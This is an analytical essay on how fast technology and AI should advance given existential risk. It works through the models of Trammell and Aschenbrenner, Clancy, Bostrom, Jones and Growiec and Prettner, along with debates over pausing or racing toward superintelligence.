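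Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. That is surely right, but it does not show that one developer's good choices outweigh the speed it adds to the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders have had less reason to rely on that since February.

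Anthropic has probably made its rivals somewhat more careful in ways that required little sacrifice, and it has certainly helped speed up the race. Which effect is larger depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The six-week delay to its next model tests Amodei's theory more severely than audits or published policies do, because Anthropic is giving up time. Rivals can delay their own models too, or they can use the time to catch up.

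## The proposal to grow faster through a dangerous period

Anthropic delayed its next model because it expects a slower pace to be safer. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, argue nearly the opposite about technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the latest version of which came out on December 23, 2025. They object that earlier studies treated halting technological development as perfectly safe. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses, and stopping would leave those dangers in place and remove the chance to invent a way out of them. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high."

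### Less time in danger

Suppose that all the danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Call that level A, the hazard rate δ(A), and the speed of progress v. A world that gains v units of technology a year spends 1/v years on each unit, so its cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

and its chance of survival is e^(−X). The world has to pass through the same levels of technology at any speed, but a faster world spends less time at each.

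For example, if the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for 50 years and then falls to zero, cumulative risk is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If the world moves through the same stages twice as fast, the danger lasts 25 years, cumulative risk is 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78 percent.

If the hazard rate is still rising, faster progress brings the worst years sooner and makes the next decade more dangerous than it would have been. Speeding up can therefore look like a mistake to the people living through it, because they face the added danger before they benefit from the dangerous period ending sooner.

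The proposal works only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. Otherwise a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary burst of growth can't prevent it. Standing still would make a catastrophe certain because the hazard rate would stay constant. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 90 percent after a century, 37 percent after a thousand years and almost nothing after ten thousand. Going back to an earlier time would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

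Halting growth becomes fatal only over a very long time. Trammell discussed the numbers in the comments on leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's online post about an early draft. He supposed that the current hazard rate was 1 percent a century and guessed that most of it came from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals and an unstable climate. Halting growth might then lower the rate to 0.8 percent, which would give humanity an even chance of lasting about 8,700 years.

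The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent stagnation than against a pause. Even at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a one-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile if people used the year to reduce the risk of the next step by more than that.

### Richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it falls because people care more about safety as they get richer.

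In their model, A is also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning profitable but risky methods. The hazard rate is

δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are constants. Technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same (α is positive). But a society that kept its standard of living constant and put all its gains from technology into safety could lower the hazard rate (β is greater than α).

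A planner chooses x to get the best balance of consumption and safety. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal and the future they might lose is poor too, so the planner accepts every risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so the planner starts to spend on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. In "Securing Posterity", published in *Works in Progress*, Aschenbrenner compares this to the theory that pollution rises as countries industrialize and falls once they are rich enough to clean up.

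In this model, faster growth may also lead the planner to start spending on safety sooner, because people who expect to be much richer have more to lose in a catastrophe.

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 1.5, each doubling adds about 71 percent as much as the one before. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1, and many economists estimate that it is.

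The December 2024 version of the paper includes a simulation that starts in 1949, the first year in which the superpowers could have fought a nuclear war. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and γ is 1.5. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2 percent around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent.

If the world could suddenly skip ten years of this path, it would avoid a cumulative risk of about 0.011, and the chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for skipping a whole decade, but it would matter a lot to anyone who cares about all future generations.

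The planner in the simulation gives up no consumption for safety before about 2049, but by 2149 the formula requires society to give up at least 70 percent of what it could consume. Even then, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the late start is unrealistic and say that a small change to the formula would remove it. The huge sacrifices later on are harder to avoid, because the model relies on them to make the world safe.

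Rich countries spend more on safety than they used to. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, notes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, whereas nearly all the benefit of preventing human extinction goes to others. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed at smaller disasters. Even a thousand times as much would be only a tenth of a percent of world income.

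### When the steps themselves are dangerous

Speed affects transition risk differently. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post compared the problem to crossing a street in the rain. Running keeps a person drier because the rain has less time to fall on them, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, the person would hit the same number at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this transition risk as a yearly hazard that grows with v^ζ, where ζ is the Greek letter zeta. Each unit of technology takes 1/v years, so the risk per unit grows with v^(ζ−1):

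- If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the risk.
- If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no direct difference. Each discovery carries a fixed danger, and haste only brings the date forward. The economist Charles Jones effectively assumes this in his models of AI.
- If ζ is above 1, haste adds risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total doubles.

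A value above 1 is plausible when people learn from one experiment how to do the next one safely, because they can't apply what they learn if they run both at once.

The world probably faces both kinds of risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.01 a year, and each unit of technology also carries a transition risk of 0.0025 times the speed at which people develop it. The total risk per unit is

0.01/v + 0.0025v

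| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.00125 | 0.02 | 0.02125 |

The safest speed is 2, so a world moving at 1 should speed up and a world moving at 4 should slow down. The safest speed in this example is the square root of the state risk divided by 0.0025. If the state risk were only 0.001 a year, the safest speed would be about 0.6, and a world moving at 1 would be going too fast.

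The latest version of the paper reaches a similar conclusion. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite when haste adds risk, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be lower than the present one. Knowing whether the world is growing faster or slower than the safest rate would require measuring both risks, and nobody has done that.

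Good policy can make speeding up safer even when ζ is above 1. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety, and some precautions cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses costs about the same whether biologists are running one risky project or ten, although other precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

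### When safety can't keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which growth is fatal. In it, safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time.

For example, suppose t is in decades and the hazard starts at 0.1 per decade. Technology grows as the square root of 1 + t on a slow path and as (1 + t)^1.5 on a fast path.

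| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Technology after 990 years, compared with the start | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Chance of surviving 990 years | 84% | 17% |
| Chance of surviving indefinitely | 82% | 0% |

Policy keeps improving on both paths, and the hazard rate falls toward zero. On the fast path, however, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

The proposal depends on whether safety improves with technology or with the passage of time. Some safeguards, such as better vaccines, come directly from technological progress, and a rich society can buy others. But governments take time to pass laws, train inspectors and learn to trust one another. Congress took decades to pass an effective law on steamboat boilers, and faster boats would probably not have made it act much sooner. Accidents and new wealth do prompt governments to act, as supporters of faster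 growth can point out, but no government could respond to an accident that killed everyone.

### Ten governments instead of one

The planner in the model can be impatient and care little about distant generations, but there is only one planner. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, thought relying on a single planner was the main flaw in the early version. In a comment that a reader quoted under leopold's post, he objected that treating safety as a single global choice is "assuming away approximately all of the problem."

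Shulman pointed out that a world making decisions in this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would have nobody to fight. It would also have prepared properly for a coronavirus after the SARS outbreak. In reality, even the largest country has only a small fraction of the world's people, so it gets only a small fraction of the benefit of making the world safer. Politicians also think about the next election. Rivals may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

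Under the simulation's formula, ten equal countries that chose their safety policies separately, each counting only the harm to its own people, would start paying for safety about 80 years later than the single planner. By then the hazard rate would be nearly 0.9 percent a year, about five times its peak under the planner. The chance of long-term survival would be roughly 11 percent instead of 65 percent.

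Faster growth would still help these ten countries, because they would become willing to pay sooner. But skipping ten years would raise their chance of survival by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while agreeing to act as one would raise it by more than 50 points. In 2019 Trammell suggested that someone should compare the value of growth with that of international coordination, and on these numbers coordination is worth far more.

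This calculation still understates the danger of rivalry, because it assumes that the only harm comes from countries neglecting safety. If fear led them to spend part of their new wealth on more dangerous weapons, as Shulman expects, growth might not make them safer. The Cold War partly supports his view, since two increasingly rich countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and had several near misses. They later cut their arsenals, but mainly because their relations improved.

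Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the argument depends on policy. They write that slowing down would lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They consider this unusual, though people who have studied arms races may expect it.

### Will the danger pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will ever fall very far. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by a long period of very low risk. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, explains his three objections to Aschenbrenner's early version:

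1. In that version danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying dangers come from technology. Engineered diseases, for example, become more likely as people get better at making viruses, whether or not anyone is consuming more.
2. More work on safety may not be enough. People could learn to deflect asteroids away from Earth, but somebody could use the same skill to steer one toward it.
3. Even if it would be best for societies to spend more on safety, they may not do it.

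Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrote the model so that danger depends directly on technology, which largely answers the first objection. The other two still apply, because the new model assumes that enough spending can always lower the hazard rate and that a planner will choose to spend that much.

Thorstad also considers whether the danger might end because people become wiser or settle other planets, and finds neither argument convincing. Other planets would give little protection against hostile AI or terrorists with engineered diseases, because both could follow people there. He leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. Some readers of Harris's summary thought this was the strongest argument. One of them, Wei Dai, argued that a civilization that had already discovered nearly everything could build defenses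 against every known danger and would face few unknown ones.

If Thorstad is right, cumulative risk is infinite and no growth rate can make humanity safe forever, though the growth rate would still affect how long humanity lasts. A world that stopped growing at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would last 1,000 years on average. If it kept growing and its hazard rate settled permanently at 1 percent, it would last little more than a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy in such cases.

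Thorstad concludes that reducing this century's extinction risk is valuable, but not so valuable that people should sacrifice everything else for it. If each century of human life is worth 1 and every century carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, the future is worth 4 in expectation, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2 percent a century, the future is worth 49, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain in both cases is half a century's worth of human life. On this view, the case for giving up growth for safety is weaker, and so, equally, is the case for speeding up growth for the sake of the distant future.

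### All of technology, or one part of it

The basic result applies to growth that moves every technology forward together. A race usually speeds up one technology and leaves the others behind.

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and a defense against it in 15, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year between the two. The world then faces five dangerous years and a cumulative risk of about 5 percent. If all research goes twice as fast, the technology arrives after 5 years and the defense after 7.5, so the risk falls to about 2.5 percent. If a race doubles the speed of only the dangerous technology, it arrives after 5 years, the defense still takes 15, and the risk rises to about 10 percent. Speeding up only the defense enough for it to arrive first would remove the risk.

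Clancy describes a similar problem for a philanthropist whose grants make biology research more efficient. The grants might help terrorists engineer viruses before AI has produced good defenses, whereas without the grants the defenses would have been ready in time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. Safety spending lowers the risk at any speed in the model. 2PM, a business newsletter, was therefore wrong even within the model when it drew a much broader lesson from the paper, telling executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure."

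AI is a harder case than most, because it could speed up every other technology, including defenses. Someone who expects this could argue that an AI race is close to the balanced growth in the model. But the simulation shows how little extra danger such a race could afford. If it moved all of technology forward by ten years, it would avoid a cumulative risk of about 0.011, so it would make the world less safe if it added more than about one percentage point of danger itself. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a race adds far more danger than that. The true figure could be much smaller and still outweigh ten years of progress. (Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to develop superintelligence deals with this one technology directly.)

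### What a year of science is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask how growth affects survival. Clancy asks whether faster science is worth its risks once its ordinary benefits are included. He considers only one danger, that advances in biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He leaves out AI because companies, not universities, lead that research.

He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as such viruses become possible. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d each year of dying from one. The parent can't prevent this but could delay it by a year by pausing all science for a year. If science continues and the child dies, the child loses a lifetime's well-being, U, and so does a future grandchild, who will never be born. The expected loss from continuing is therefore 2dU.

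The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 percent, which makes a lifetime about 0.125 percent better. It also lengthens lives enough to add another 0.26 percent. Continuing is worthwhile if

2d < 0.125% + 0.26%

so the break-even value of d is about 0.2 percent a year. Clancy's more detailed models put it between about 0.12 and 0.15 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, that is roughly 10 million to 12 million extra deaths every year.

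To estimate the actual danger, he relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events, and the rest were experts on particular risks. The superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance, and the experts about 10 percent, that an engineered disease will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Clancy estimates that these and related forecasts imply about 160,000 to 3 million extra deaths a year, or between 0.002 and 0.04 percent of the population. Even the higher figure is well below break-even. If that were the whole danger, science would clearly be worth continuing, and Clancy calculates that an average dollar spent on it does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

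The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, then in one version of the model speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present well-being. That threshold is vastly higher if the superforecasters are right.

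Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, who have a better record on questions whose answers can be checked. But nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biological threats. Both groups expected the yearly risk from engineered diseases to be lower after 2050 than in the two decades before, with the experts' estimate falling from 0.35 percent to 0.05 percent. If the risk falls because of better science, speeding up science could shorten the dangerous period, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest. But if it falls because of better policing or international agreements, faster science would just make the viruses available sooner.

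## The proposal to choose the date of superintelligence

While Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including aging.

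Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work and doesn't claim that this view is correct overall.

### Forty years or 1,400

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. It then raises life expectancy if

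(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on years in the distant future. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 percent. If people valued each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the highest worthwhile risk would be about 44 percent. At that rate, 1,400 years would be worth only 33 of today's years, and 40 years would be worth 18.

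### How long to wait

The first calculation compares launching now with never launching. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the present rate. These are some of the waits that maximize life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
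|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper's own table misprints the 31 years as 14.3, as a reader pointed out.)

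Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, waiting a year makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, while about 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the launch is soon safe enough that waiting longer gains little. The longest waits come in between, when research is slow but still reduces the risk enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay.

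A simpler version of the model shows where the waiting should stop. Let P be the launch risk, s the rate at which research reduces it, and m the yearly hazard of waiting. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch by about sP. It also costs about m(1 − P), because some people who would have benefited from a safe launch die first. The two are equal when

P = m / (m + s)

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, and that m, the annual rate of ordinary deaths, is 2.5 percent. The first year of waiting then gains about 4 percentage points from lower risk and loses 2 to ordinary deaths. After about three years, the risk is down to 11 percent and the gain from further waiting equals the loss, so that is the best time to launch.

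If instead only the survival of humanity matters, and the existential risk from everything else is 0.1 percent a year, it is better to wait about 18 years, until the launch risk falls to 0.5 percent. The two answers differ because a death from cancer is a reason against delay in the first calculation but not in the second.

The underlying trade-off, between the state risk of waiting and the transition risk of launching, comes from a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the background hazard rate.

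### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Researchers can learn a limited amount from weaker systems, but once the more advanced system is built, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until the system exists and a pause between building it and launching it widely.

In one scenario, the launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system is ready, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, whether the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent. If developers could immediately build a system that would normally take five years, the best strategy in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

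This advice assumes that developers will pause when the system is ready, and that the most useful safety research can't be done until then. If they don't pause, hurrying only makes the danger arrive sooner.

Bostrom also considers the case where developers can test the system before deciding when to launch. Testing adds the option value described in the discussion of gene splicing, because developers can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent.

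The best date varies from person to person. In the simple example, someone with a life expectancy of ten years would want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would wait nearly five years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier date, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### What Bostrom argued in 2003

Bostrom's best-known earlier paper on the subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), took into account everyone who might ever live. He estimated that each second's delay in settling our part of the universe could mean the loss of at least 100 trillion potential lives. Even a long delay would still lose only a tiny share of the future, as Toby Ord's later estimate also implies. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

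The two papers are consistent, since the 2003 paper already noted that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. But the two views lead to such different answers that the choice between them matters more than almost any number in the models.

### Longer lives or more consumption

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where the benefit is mainly higher consumption. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the answer depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value:

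| γ | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, people keep gambling for more wealth. If it is 2, they soon have most of what money can give them and much more to lose, so they become less willing to gamble. But when Jones assumed that AI would also reduce mortality, people were willing to take far more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra purchases do.

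In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a one-time gamble in which AI either takes over the economy's main decisions and serves people well, raising growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, or kills everyone immediately. With future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the 0.28 percent figure as 0.0028 percent, apparently because the paper did not convert the 0.0028 in its results to a percentage.)

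Growiec and Prettner consider values of γ above 1 more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, they measure benefits only by consumption, so their low figures don't refute Bostrom, who counts the benefit of staying alive. Their results also depend heavily on the discount rate. With γ at 1.5, their planner makes a choice many people would reject, accepting certain extinction as long as it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The planner accepts this because well-being that far in the future counts for only about 0.3 percent of what it does today.

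### Objections and replies

Readers raised most of the main objections in the discussion under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom answered some of them there.

One reader objected that if future people don't count, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a whole, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He added that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but governments don't act as if human extinction would be harmless once everyone now alive had died happy.

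Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, since many also want their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that his paper does consider love for one's family, and that people who want more time for their grandchildren may also want an early cure for their parents. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

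Even a modest wish to help future generations changes the results. Another reader considered the case in which the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, where the best wait is 8 months. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they would wait 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

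The same reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the launch risk mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The first calculation would then favor killing 97 percent of people if the other 3 percent could live slightly more than 1,400 years. Most people would find that outcome monstrous, but it seems better than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

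Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a risky technology proceed. The reader replied that launching can also be optimal at very high risk in the fuller models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk reaches 32 percent. Bostrom's answer is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but it means that the best date in his tables is not necessarily the date people ought to choose.

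Others questioned whether everyone would receive the longer lives. If only a tenth of people did, the average would still be 176 years, and the first calculation would favor a launch at any risk below 77 percent. But the other nine-tenths would be taking that risk without living any longer. The models also omit the possibility that a launch could leave people worse off than dead, for example if whoever controlled the AI enslaved everyone else.

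Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. In one scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, a dramatic fall in mortality before the launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste while leaving himself room to deny that he recommends it. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that his analysis is similarly useful whoever decides about AI. That explains why he wrote the paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because a surgeon would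 still need permission from eight billion people to operate on them, even if the average patient would benefit.

Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. By September, Amodei was asking for a slower race.

### Waiting until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used in his calibration, published a plan for a much longer delay. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

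According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, wants AI companies to disclose "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work without being able to run their systems.

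Life would still change under the plan. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes extremely fast economic growth during the slowdown, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Supporters of faster AI development dismiss the fears behind the plan. Some people who share those fears think the plan is too weak. They worry that a researcher could find a much more efficient way to build AI, which would make limits on large data centers irrelevant, so they want to restrict the publication of new methods. Kokotajlo replies that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the danger.

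Under the simple rule, the initial risk needed to justify a ten-year delay depends on whether ordinary deaths are counted. If they are, and research reduces the launch risk at 20 percent a year, ten years is the best wait only if the initial risk is about 82 percent. If only existential risk counts, an initial risk of about 4 percent is enough. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to delay it by ten years.

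At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. Superintelligence could not have saved all of them, and the AI systems that the plan allows would probably save some, so the number of deaths caused by the delay would be lower, though still very large.

### The reversal test

People often prefer the present state of affairs just because it is familiar. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) proposes a test for this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they may be biased toward the status quo.

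Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Someone who opposes making people smarter rarely wants to make them less smart, and it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best level. There can be good reasons to keep things as they are, since a change may itself be costly or risky, or people may have adapted to the current state.

The same test applies to the date of superintelligence. Someone who thinks that delaying it by five years would be a disaster, and that bringing it forward by five years would be reckless, should explain why the expected date is the right one. Competition, investors' money and the supply of chips determine that date. Nobody chose it to balance lives against risks, so it would be a coincidence if it were the best one.

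Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal. Suppose a breakthrough was about to bring superintelligence five years closer, and governments passed rules that pushed it back to the original date. If the breakthrough then turned out to be a mistake, the rules would cause a five-year delay. Someone who would keep the rules anyway has reason to support such a delay today, unless their only reason for keeping the rules is the trouble of repealing them.

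The test can't show whether the date should be earlier or later. It also leaves out the effects that a ban or a crash program would have besides changing the date.

### When nobody controls the date

Bostrom's models assume that someone can choose when to launch superintelligence, though he acknowledges that nobody can. With several developers, the launch date depends largely on whoever is least willing to wait.

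Under the simple rule, a rival can greatly change the decision. Suppose a laboratory thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as death, and sees a 30 percent chance each year that the rival will launch first. Its hazard of waiting rises from 2.5 to 32.5 percent a year. With safety research advancing at 20 percent a year, it would launch at any risk below 62 percent, instead of waiting for the risk to fall to 11 percent. If it thought the rival's system would be just as safe and good for everyone, it would have no reason to hurry because of the rival. As in the 2013 model of AI races, hostility between developers makes the race more dangerous.

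Honest disagreement about the risk has a similar effect. Suppose three developers follow the original rule, but one puts the initial risk at 10 percent, another at 20 and another at 40. They would wait zero, three and six years, respectively. The most optimistic developer would therefore set the launch date for the world, even if the other two were better informed.

Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. This needs no new authority, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he says the leader's advantage is only a few months, while many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. A longer pause would need an agreement. For example, the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle.

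He lists many ways such efforts could fail. A pause might come too early, so that people learned little from it and refused to accept another when it mattered. Development might move to secret military programs or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but a race has dangers of its own, including secret military programs, so the list doesn't show that racing is safer.

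An authority strong enough to prevent a race might also delay superintelligence for too long. Each time the date came up, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more years, while older and sicker people died. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay.
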